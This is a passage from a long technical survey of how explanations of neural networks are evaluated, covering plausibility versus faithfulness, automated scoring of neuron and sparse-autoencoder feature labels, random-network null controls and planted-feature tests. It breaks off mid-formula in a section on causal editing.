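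The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the related question. Others led people away from a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often have language models make the predictions instead. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved prediction accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger language model and 30 for a weaker one, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison is rough because the people saw only a subset of the material. On that subset, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

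*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can do well on such tests while making little use of the explanations. The models had to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was right half the time, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Without an explanation, a language model given only a task description and the class names still scored above 70% on several datasets, which means it shared many of the classifier's mistakes.

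Adding explanations changed scores little, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry, while another produced only words about professors and scholarship as evidence against that class. The average score was 71.2% with either method.

Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", but this creates another. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for. It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

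### Who benefits from a convincing explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers shouldn't pursue plausibility at all. They see it as a goal of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People explain things for many purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading, but someone who uses an AI system wants to understand its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is right. Designers who reward an explainer for being convincing are therefore optimizing for something other than what the user wants. The conflict is worst when the decision is wrong, because a persuasive explanation might hide a mistake that a faithful one would reveal.

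They imagine a classifier that reads the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" and wrongly labels it negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the result. But the component that highlights the reasons for a decision was trained on words people had marked, and people avoid citing a country's name as a reason to call a review negative, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The user sees what looks like an innocent misreading and doesn't learn about the bias.

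Jacovi and Goldberg do not object to a faithful explanation that is also convincing. They think users should first understand how the system decided and then judge whether its reasoning was sensible. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, suspect that demand for user-friendly explanations is already making language models' explanations more plausible but less faithful, though they argue for this without measuring it.

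### When plausible explanations are also faithful

There is some evidence that the two properties go together. Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model to find which activations mattered for its answers and which mattered for its explanations. They changed a few words in a question to change the right answer. Then they restored activations from the original run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each one brought back the original answer or explanation. They counted an explanation as more faithful if the same activations mattered for both.

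Models that scored higher on this measure also tended to get higher plausibility ratings from GPT-4o. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because they tested only six models. Larger models and those tuned for chat generally did better on both measures, so general ability could explain the correlation. The measure is also a proxy, because an explanation could depend on the same activations as the answer and still give a false reason for it. *LExT* (2025) compared models on medical questions and found that some did well on both properties and others did badly on both. It also describes explanations that seemed to match human expectations without reflecting the model's reasoning.

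Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six methods of scoring how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision. Shapley values and LIME were the most faithful overall, judged by how the classifier's predictions changed when certain words were blanked out. On two datasets, these two methods also shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert. Four words chosen at random would match about half of GPT-4's, though, because the texts averaged only seven to nine words. The methods' full word rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's.

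GPT-4's own word rankings are stronger evidence, because they were generally more faithful than those from the four methods based on gradients or attention, even though GPT-4 had no access to the classifiers. A likely reason is that the classifiers often relied on the same words a person would. When they do, a plausible explanation will often be faithful too. But an explanation would be most useful when a network has reached its answer in a strange way, and we can't tell from its plausibility when that has happened.

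Neither study selected explanations for plausibility, so their results don't show what would happen if someone did. If greater general ability makes a model's explanations both more convincing and more faithful, switching to a more capable model would improve both qualities. But having a better writer polish a weak model's explanations would make them more convincing without making them more faithful, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. A correlation across six models also doesn't show that a judge can pick the most faithful of many explanations of one answer, since those explanations may differ mostly in tone and detail.

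## Scoring explanations by how well they predict activations

Unlike a plausibility rating, a prediction of when a neuron will be active can be checked against the network's actual activations. Checking such predictions by hand is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons or an SAE with millions of features, so since 2023 researchers have had language models both write the labels and make the predictions. They now routinely use the resulting automated interpretability scores to grade labels and compare SAEs.

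### Explain, simulate, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 received these texts, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short label. A simulator, also GPT-4, then received only the label and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.

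The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose the rain neuron's activations on "The rain stopped at noon" are 0, 8, 2, 0 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97. Doubling every prediction would not change it, because correlation measures how closely two lists rise and fall together, regardless of scale.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample gives the simulator little to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, which were higher. Their gold standard was a third measure, which cost too much to use widely. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the network's output moves (D₁), then compares this with the movement when the neuron is fixed at its average (D₂):

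ablation score = 1 − D₁ / D₂

A score of 1 means that the output is the same with simulated activations as with real ones. Prediction errors lower the score when they change the output. But the score still measures how well a label predicts activations, and a label could score well without describing the neuron's effect.

In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. It also acknowledged that even high-scoring labels describe correlations, which might not hold on unusual text. For example, a neuron active on full stops could be counting sentences or signalling that the next word needs a capital letter.

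The researchers got much higher scores by explaining directions in the activation space instead of individual neurons. They took random directions, had GPT-4 label them, and repeatedly adjusted each direction to fit its label better. In one layer, these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The procedure did not check whether the network used the directions.

### Detection and fuzzing

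In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the pipeline to SAEs and replaced simulation with simpler questions. They recorded each feature's activations over 10 million tokens. For each feature, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short passages that activated it, with the active tokens marked, and wrote a label. A scoring model then used the label in one of two tests.

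In detection, the scoring model reads unmarked passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the scoring model classifies whether they fit the label. The marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature in some passages and other tokens in the rest. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive items accepted and the share of negative items rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. A label that names the right tokens but omits the context they need to activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

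| Score | What the scoring model predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation of every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |

The costs are for 100 passages per feature with Llama as the scoring model. For the human ratings, people read passages and judged how well 81 labels described the activations in them. These ratings measure plausibility, so the last column shows how far the scores agree with human judgements of which labels are plausible.

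EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, explained in 2024 that a label can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall, meaning that it covers most of the cases where the feature is active, but low precision, because it also covers many where the feature is inactive. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall. Simulation favours the broad label. Detection is also a weak test of precision when it relies on random passages, because few of them contain a near miss such as "bus stop".

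As a stricter test, the group had a language model write ten sentences to fit each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences did not activate the labeled feature. Either those labels left out some necessary context or the model wrote poor examples.

### The best labels of 2023, tested again

Huang and colleagues directly tested the precision and recall of OpenAI's labels. Roughly 1,700 neurons, about the top 0.6%, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and they sampled 300 of these. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the label. A manual check found that over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

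The average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons were inactive on about a third of the examples their labels covered. The average recall was 0.50, so the labels missed half of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels did contain information.

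Among these 300 labels, which all had original scores between 0.8 and 1, the correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1. A label scoring 0.95 was therefore no more likely to be accurate than one scoring 0.82, though the score could still help separate good labels from bad ones across a wider range. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, a proxy measure became much less informative among the top scorers.

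Huang and colleagues also showed how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. All five top texts contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. It makes a mistake only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the probability of this is

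1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the score misses the error 99.5% of the time. A test with examples chosen using the label would reveal the error immediately, because half of those examples would contain "2001" and the precision would be 0.50.

The same arithmetic applies to detection. With 100 random passages in which the neuron is inactive, there is a 10% chance that at least one contains "2001". Even if one does, misclassifying it lowers the balanced accuracy by only half a percentage point.

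Some labels are hard to test because it's unclear what they cover. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to".

### Choosing neurons by their labels

Huang and colleagues' second test was whether the labels could locate the neurons that a network uses for a concept. They picked common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. For each concept, they chose two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They then ran interchange interventions on groups of neurons. For example, copying in values from a sentence about Italy should change the answer from "Ottawa" to "Rome".

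They chose the neurons in three ways. The first group contained neurons whose labels mentioned the concept, ranked by score. The second contained neurons whose activations correlated best with the relevant tokens in the test inputs, such as the names of countries. The third was random. They varied the size of the groups from 1% of the neurons to all of them and counted how often the output changed as expected.

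Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks, and both did far worse than neurons chosen by correlation. The exception was labels about numbers, which beat random choice but were still far behind correlation. Swapping all the neurons changed the output on every task, so the interventions themselves worked. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect.

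Reading the labels would therefore have been almost no help to someone who wanted to edit what GPT-2 XL does with a concept. Individual labels were unlikely to pass this test, though, because Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This suggests that neurons are too small a unit for such edits. Simple correlation succeeded, which shows that observing activations can help to find neurons that matter, but the GPT-4 labels described those activations too poorly to do the same.

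Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scores for SAE features had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. To compute an intervention score, they had a model write text with and without a feature amplified, then measured how much more predictable the feature's label became to a reader of the amplified text. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fit the text that activated it. A researcher who kept only labels with high fuzzing scores would tend to lose features like this.

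### The same neuron in different texts

Every label also depends on the texts in which someone looked for activations. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with BERT, an early language model from Google, by listing the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. Lists from three sources had different themes, though each on its own would support a confident label. The sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with dates, and those from novels showed characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

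The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. But both annotators also found one in 82% of the sets of sentences that lay furthest along a random direction in activation space. Across four collections of text, each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns.

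Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the activations. Sentences from one dataset occupy their own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie near each other within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a theme, even if the direction doesn't represent anything in the network. Sentences from another dataset occupy a different region, so the theme changes. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets.

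Looking only at a neuron's highest activations misses part of what it does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's impact on the output is spread quite evenly across all inputs. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the highest-activating examples were specific but did worse on weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range of activations did better on weak ones, but some were too broad to be meaningful.

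Scores remain sensitive to such choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the corpus, the sampling of examples, the model that writes the labels and the phrasing. These choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture did. Detection was most sensitive to the corpus, and simulation to the random draw of examples. Fuzzing was unreliable under every condition. If two papers report scores of 0.80 and 0.75 for their SAEs, the difference may come entirely from the pipelines.

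### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature correctly and still fit many others. McCann (2026) counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 SAE features from two language models (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*). The features had 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. For example, 101 features had the label "plural nouns".

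These features were not interchangeable. According to notes in the dataset, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra, another in scientific writing, and some predict particular words such as "are". McCann also expresses the loss in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 on average, leaving 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

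Detection can't reveal the problem because it compares texts that activate a feature with random texts. "Plural nouns" may pass that test for all 101 features. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each feature with its closest neighbours. The scoring model would receive one text that activates the feature but not the neighbour, and another that does the reverse, and would pick the one that fits the label better. A label that fits both equally would score 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score, and McCann has not yet run it.

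Human experts wrote the labels in this dataset, usually in three words or fewer. McCann expects features to share machine-written labels at least as often, but this is untested. Machine-written labels are often a full sentence long, so exact matches could well be rarer even if many labels mean nearly the same thing. The dataset also contains many features about the same grammatical topics, which raises the rate of shared labels. Sharing a label is only a fault if someone uses the label to pick out one feature, as in the claim that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" to choose a verb.

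### High scores without reading the label

If a score measures the quality of a label, it should be impossible to score highly without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that simple rules could score highly on several public datasets without using the label.

The main example comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and scores for SAE features. According to its description of fuzzing, the negative passages have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as the positive ones. But Chen reconstructed the highlighting for 500 features of a small GPT-2 model and found an average of 1.9 highlighted tokens in positive passages and 3.6 in negative ones. In positive passages, the software highlights only tokens where the activation is at least 30% of its peak. In negative passages, it sets the number of highlighted tokens to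 the average number with any activation, which is larger.

A rule that was given the number of marks in the negatives, and accepted every passage with a different number, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. Having this number is a considerable advantage, but a version of the rule that inferred it from the unlabelled passages still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a smaller set of features from Google's Gemma model, it was unclear which did better.

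Simulation data contain similar clues. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long, and the highest activation falls on the middle (ninth) token 91.3% of the time. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. OpenAI's 2023 data list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. Predicting 1 throughout those texts and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which did not see the order.

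The language models may not have been using these clues. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that positive and negative passages had matching marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but a Llama model's score changed by only 0.001. In another check, Chen removed the position clue by cutting passages at random positions, then gave a commercial model called Jev either the right label or another feature's. The label clearly mattered, since Jev's average correlation with the true activations was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the wrong ones.

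The clues are a bigger problem when someone trains a scoring model on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages without any labels, and it scored 83% as high as the same model trained with labels. Even without such training, an accuracy of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the label gets 0.97 on the same items. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score beside every result, but found no evidence that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong.

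### Tracing failures to the label or the feature

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no coherent pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help researchers tell these cases apart and tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for a Gemma model. Three language models had written labels for each feature. Three experts each spent about two hours comparing labels with passages, and a classifier extended their judgements to the features they had not examined.

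By this estimate, 45–51% of the features had good labels. Another 43–46% were active on passages in which the experts could see no common pattern. This is a failure of the SAE, so rewording the labels would not fix it. Labels that missed a real pattern in spelling or context were much rarer.

The researchers also sorted the features by score alone and compared the results with a reference set of 233 features. This method classed 58% of the features without a visible pattern as well explained. A stricter threshold would have accepted fewer of them but rejected more good labels. The experts correctly identified between 67% and 87% of the features without a pattern.

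These percentages are rough. One of the researchers made the reference set with the help of a language model, and it reflects that person's reading of the categories. The classifier agreed with the reference set much less than the experts did. Like the reputation feature, some features that seem to have no pattern may have a clear effect on the output that nobody could see from the passages that activate them. Still, all three experts agreed that most failures came from the SAE.

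### Scores and steering

Researchers want interpretable features partly so they can steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it generates text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They graded feature labels by detection. To grade steering, they had a language model rate whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

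The rankings of the SAEs by interpretability and by steering agreed weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree no more than chance. For two SAEs picked at random, the one with the better interpretability score was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and disappeared for those with many active features.

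Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on every model. On the smallest, it rose from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2. The SAE's interpretability score was almost unrelated to the size of this improvement (tau −0.069).

The paper concludes that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes for the most effective features, but its measurement doesn't establish this. It compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. The result doesn't show whether the more interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection. It suggests that anyone choosing features for steering should measure their effect on the output directly.

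### What the scores are useful for

The scores are good at identifying bad labels. In tests by Huang and colleagues and by Chen, real labels scored far better than mismatched ones, so a label that scores no better than a random one is probably wrong or too vague to use. Paulo and colleagues describe a scoring method that compares numerical representations of the label and the passages, and costs about $50 for 100,000 features. It agrees less well with human ratings than fuzzing does, but it can narrow a large dictionary to candidates worth a closer look.

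Scores can also help someone choose between two labels for the same feature, if both are tested on the same passages and the difference in scores is large. The test is more informative if it includes near misses, such as "2001" for the label about years, and texts from more than one source. Comparing SAEs is harder, because the pipeline must be identical for each one, and even then a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score nearly as well.

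Predictive accuracy is enough for some purposes. A researcher who wants to search a corpus for texts about rain can use a feature that reliably activates on them, whether or not that feature affects the network's output.

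## Controls where the right answer is known: random networks and planted features

A high score for an explanation is easier to interpret if we know how the same method scores when it ought to fail. In a null control, researchers apply the method to something that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights, so anything the method finds is a false alarm. Researchers can also build a network or a set of activations around features they chose themselves, then count how many the method recovers.

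### The dead salmon

The best-known null control comes from brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain areas where the signal seemed to track the photographs.

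The apparent brain activity in the dead salmon had a statistical explanation. A scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 130 voxels will pass by chance. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the active regions vanished when the researchers repeated the analysis with a correction for chance results. The salmon was a good control because a dead fish can't respond to photographs, so any positive result had to come from the analysis.

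### Saliency maps on random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the same reasoning to the heatmaps that are supposed to mark the important parts of an image. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change when the weights change. In the simplest case, the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its gradient-based explanation is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. Explanations from methods that process the gradient further are not guaranteed to change.

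Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and measured how similar the new maps were to the old. They also compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, were independent of both the weights and the training data. These methods had done well on other measures, and a map that traces the outlines in a photograph can look sensible regardless of what the network does.

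The result of a null control also depends on the inputs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps looked different from those of a random network. An ordinary photograph often has only one prominent object, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

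### Sentiment in an untrained network

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar false alarm in a language model in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They randomized every weight in BERT, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

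The network knew nothing about sentiment, but the probe could still learn about it. Even with random weights, a word such as "awful" leaves a fairly consistent trace in the activations, and the probe sees which sentences have negative labels. Better-than-chance accuracy therefore doesn't show that training taught the network anything about sentiment. A fairer comparison is with probes trained on random copies of the same network. For B random copies, Méloux and colleagues calculate

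p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

The test used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. At the usual 5% threshold, the trained network passes only if it beats every copy.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than the random copies, though the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network) and randomised the rest. The embeddings alone carried some information about location, but the last layers of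 the trained network did clearly better than the copies.

Some findings therefore pass the test and others fail. The test is strict with so few copies, so the failure for sentiment is weak evidence that BERT doesn't encode sentiment. Méloux and colleagues call eliminating such false alarms "a very low bar", since a method can avoid them and still describe the trained network wrongly. They cite comparable false alarms for circuits and for causal abstraction, and there is also a proof for causal abstraction.

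### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the null control on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

| Version | Weights | How tokens enter the network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained vectors |
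| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Trained vectors |
| Fully randomised | Random | One fixed random vector per token |
| Untrained | As they were before training | One fixed random vector per token |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

The randomised weights came from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Matching these matters because training changes the overall size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

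A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers graded the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test in which a model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the curves used to compute these scores overlapped for the trained and random networks at the layers tested. The noise control scored near chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random networks than between either of them and the noise control. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

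The noise control helps explain why. Its network keeps all the trained weights but no longer receives each word in a consistent form, and the labels score poorly on fuzzing. They score well on the random networks, which are untrained but do receive each word consistently. A high fuzzing score therefore seems to depend more on consistent input than on whether the network has learned anything.

The random networks' features were mostly simple. One feature in an untrained network activated on the word "papers". Another, in a fully randomised network, activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. This was a confabulation, but a reader who hadn't seen the passages might well accept it.

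Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate these features from more abstract ones. They took the passages that activated a feature most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it stayed lower.

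The noise control also had high-entropy features, so high entropy alone doesn't show that the network learned a feature. The control's features were active on many tokens with no pattern that a label could capture. In the largest model's random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning that a label correctly predicted activity across many different words. Those features are the best candidates for something the network learned. Heap and colleagues present the measure as preliminary, and a network can also learn a feature that responds to a single word.

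### Earlier results that pointed the other way

*Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, had found that automated scores did separate a trained one-layer network from a random one. Heap and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Random versions of their smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions was narrower for larger models. One possible reason is that an SAE for a larger model has more features, so each can specialise in fewer words, and a feature for a single word is easy to label.

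Another earlier study, by Karvonen and colleagues, found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual in this respect. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful on its own, so an SAE that finds the word seems to have found the concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to any one symbol. The result of the null control is therefore most worrying for language models, where researchers use SAEs the most.

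### What a random network keeps from its input

A random network still has structured input. Suppose that its input x is a sum of a few active concepts out of many, so that x = Dz + noise. Here z is a long list that is mostly zero, and D holds a direction for each concept. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The list z hasn't changed, so the concepts are active on the same inputs as before. Their directions are now those in WD instead of D, but an SAE can look for them just as well. Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a nonlinear step also seemed to keep such structure, and sometimes made it sparser. Even Gaussian noise came out looking nearly as sparse as structured data. They leave open which of these effects explains their main result.

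Defenders of SAEs can therefore reasonably reply that the SAE found patterns of text that really are present in the activations. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the labelling pipeline explained part of them. The commenter was also not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than features of the model.

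That reply defends the labels as descriptions of when features are active. But it concedes the main point, because someone studying a network usually wants to know what the network learned, and a list of patterns in English text doesn't show that. Heap and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, that average scores don't reveal whether SAEs capture anything extra from trained networks. They don't claim that SAEs capture nothing extra. The first version of their paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title, which the ICLR listing also uses, is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which places the fault with the metrics.

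### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, starting with planted features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations by adding up about 20 directions at a time, with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. Researchers can't match an SAE this closely to a real network, because nobody knows how many features the network has.

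Korznikov and colleagues measured recovery by comparing each true direction with the closest SAE entry using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first version of the test, where every feature was equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK forces exactly 20 entries to be active for each input, and the researchers suspect that this stricter rule left less room for other solutions.

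In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. By the formula for the frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE that finds only those can already rebuild much of the data. This may be how the other three explained so much variance with so few features. It doesn't explain the first version, where all features were equally common. There, the SAEs must have rebuilt the activations from combinations of the wrong directions.

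Measured recovery depends on the set-up. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides larger artificial data sets in which features are correlated and form hierarchies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark with 20 active entries, the average similarity between true features and their closest entries was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others. Recovery was more than negligible, but the three weaker designs explained 77–84% of the variance despite their low similarity scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that another design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true ones.

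### Partly random dictionaries on a real network

Real networks come without a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to a null control. Heap and colleagues had randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse: they kept a trained network, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and stopped parts of the SAE from learning. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which entries are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction of each entry. They made three restricted versions:

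- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each entry responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

If the usual tests reward an SAE for learning the right features, the fully trained one should win easily. For the BatchTopK design with about 160 active entries, the averages over three training runs were:

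| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the trained SAE's entries had an average detection accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder (0.87 in the paper's abstract). The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its entries scoring above 0.7. Some labels from restricted SAEs were quite abstract, such as words expressing kindness.

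The probing test selects the entry that best predicts a concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. Among 73,728 entries, some will match the concept by chance, the same selection effect that made the best of a thousand explanations look better than it was. The entries also respond to a trained network's activations, which already separate many concepts, so even a random direction can be useful for predicting one.

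### How the editing test searches for an answer

Causal editing ought to be harder to pass by luck, because it changes the network's output. The test, called RAVEL, starts with a fact such as "Paris is in France". The aim is to make the network place Paris in Japan while still completing "People in Paris speak" with "French". To do this, the researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and replace some of the Paris values with Tokyo values:

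new activations = Σ [(1 − mⱼ) zⱼ(Paris) + mⱼ zⱼ(Tokyo)] dⱼ

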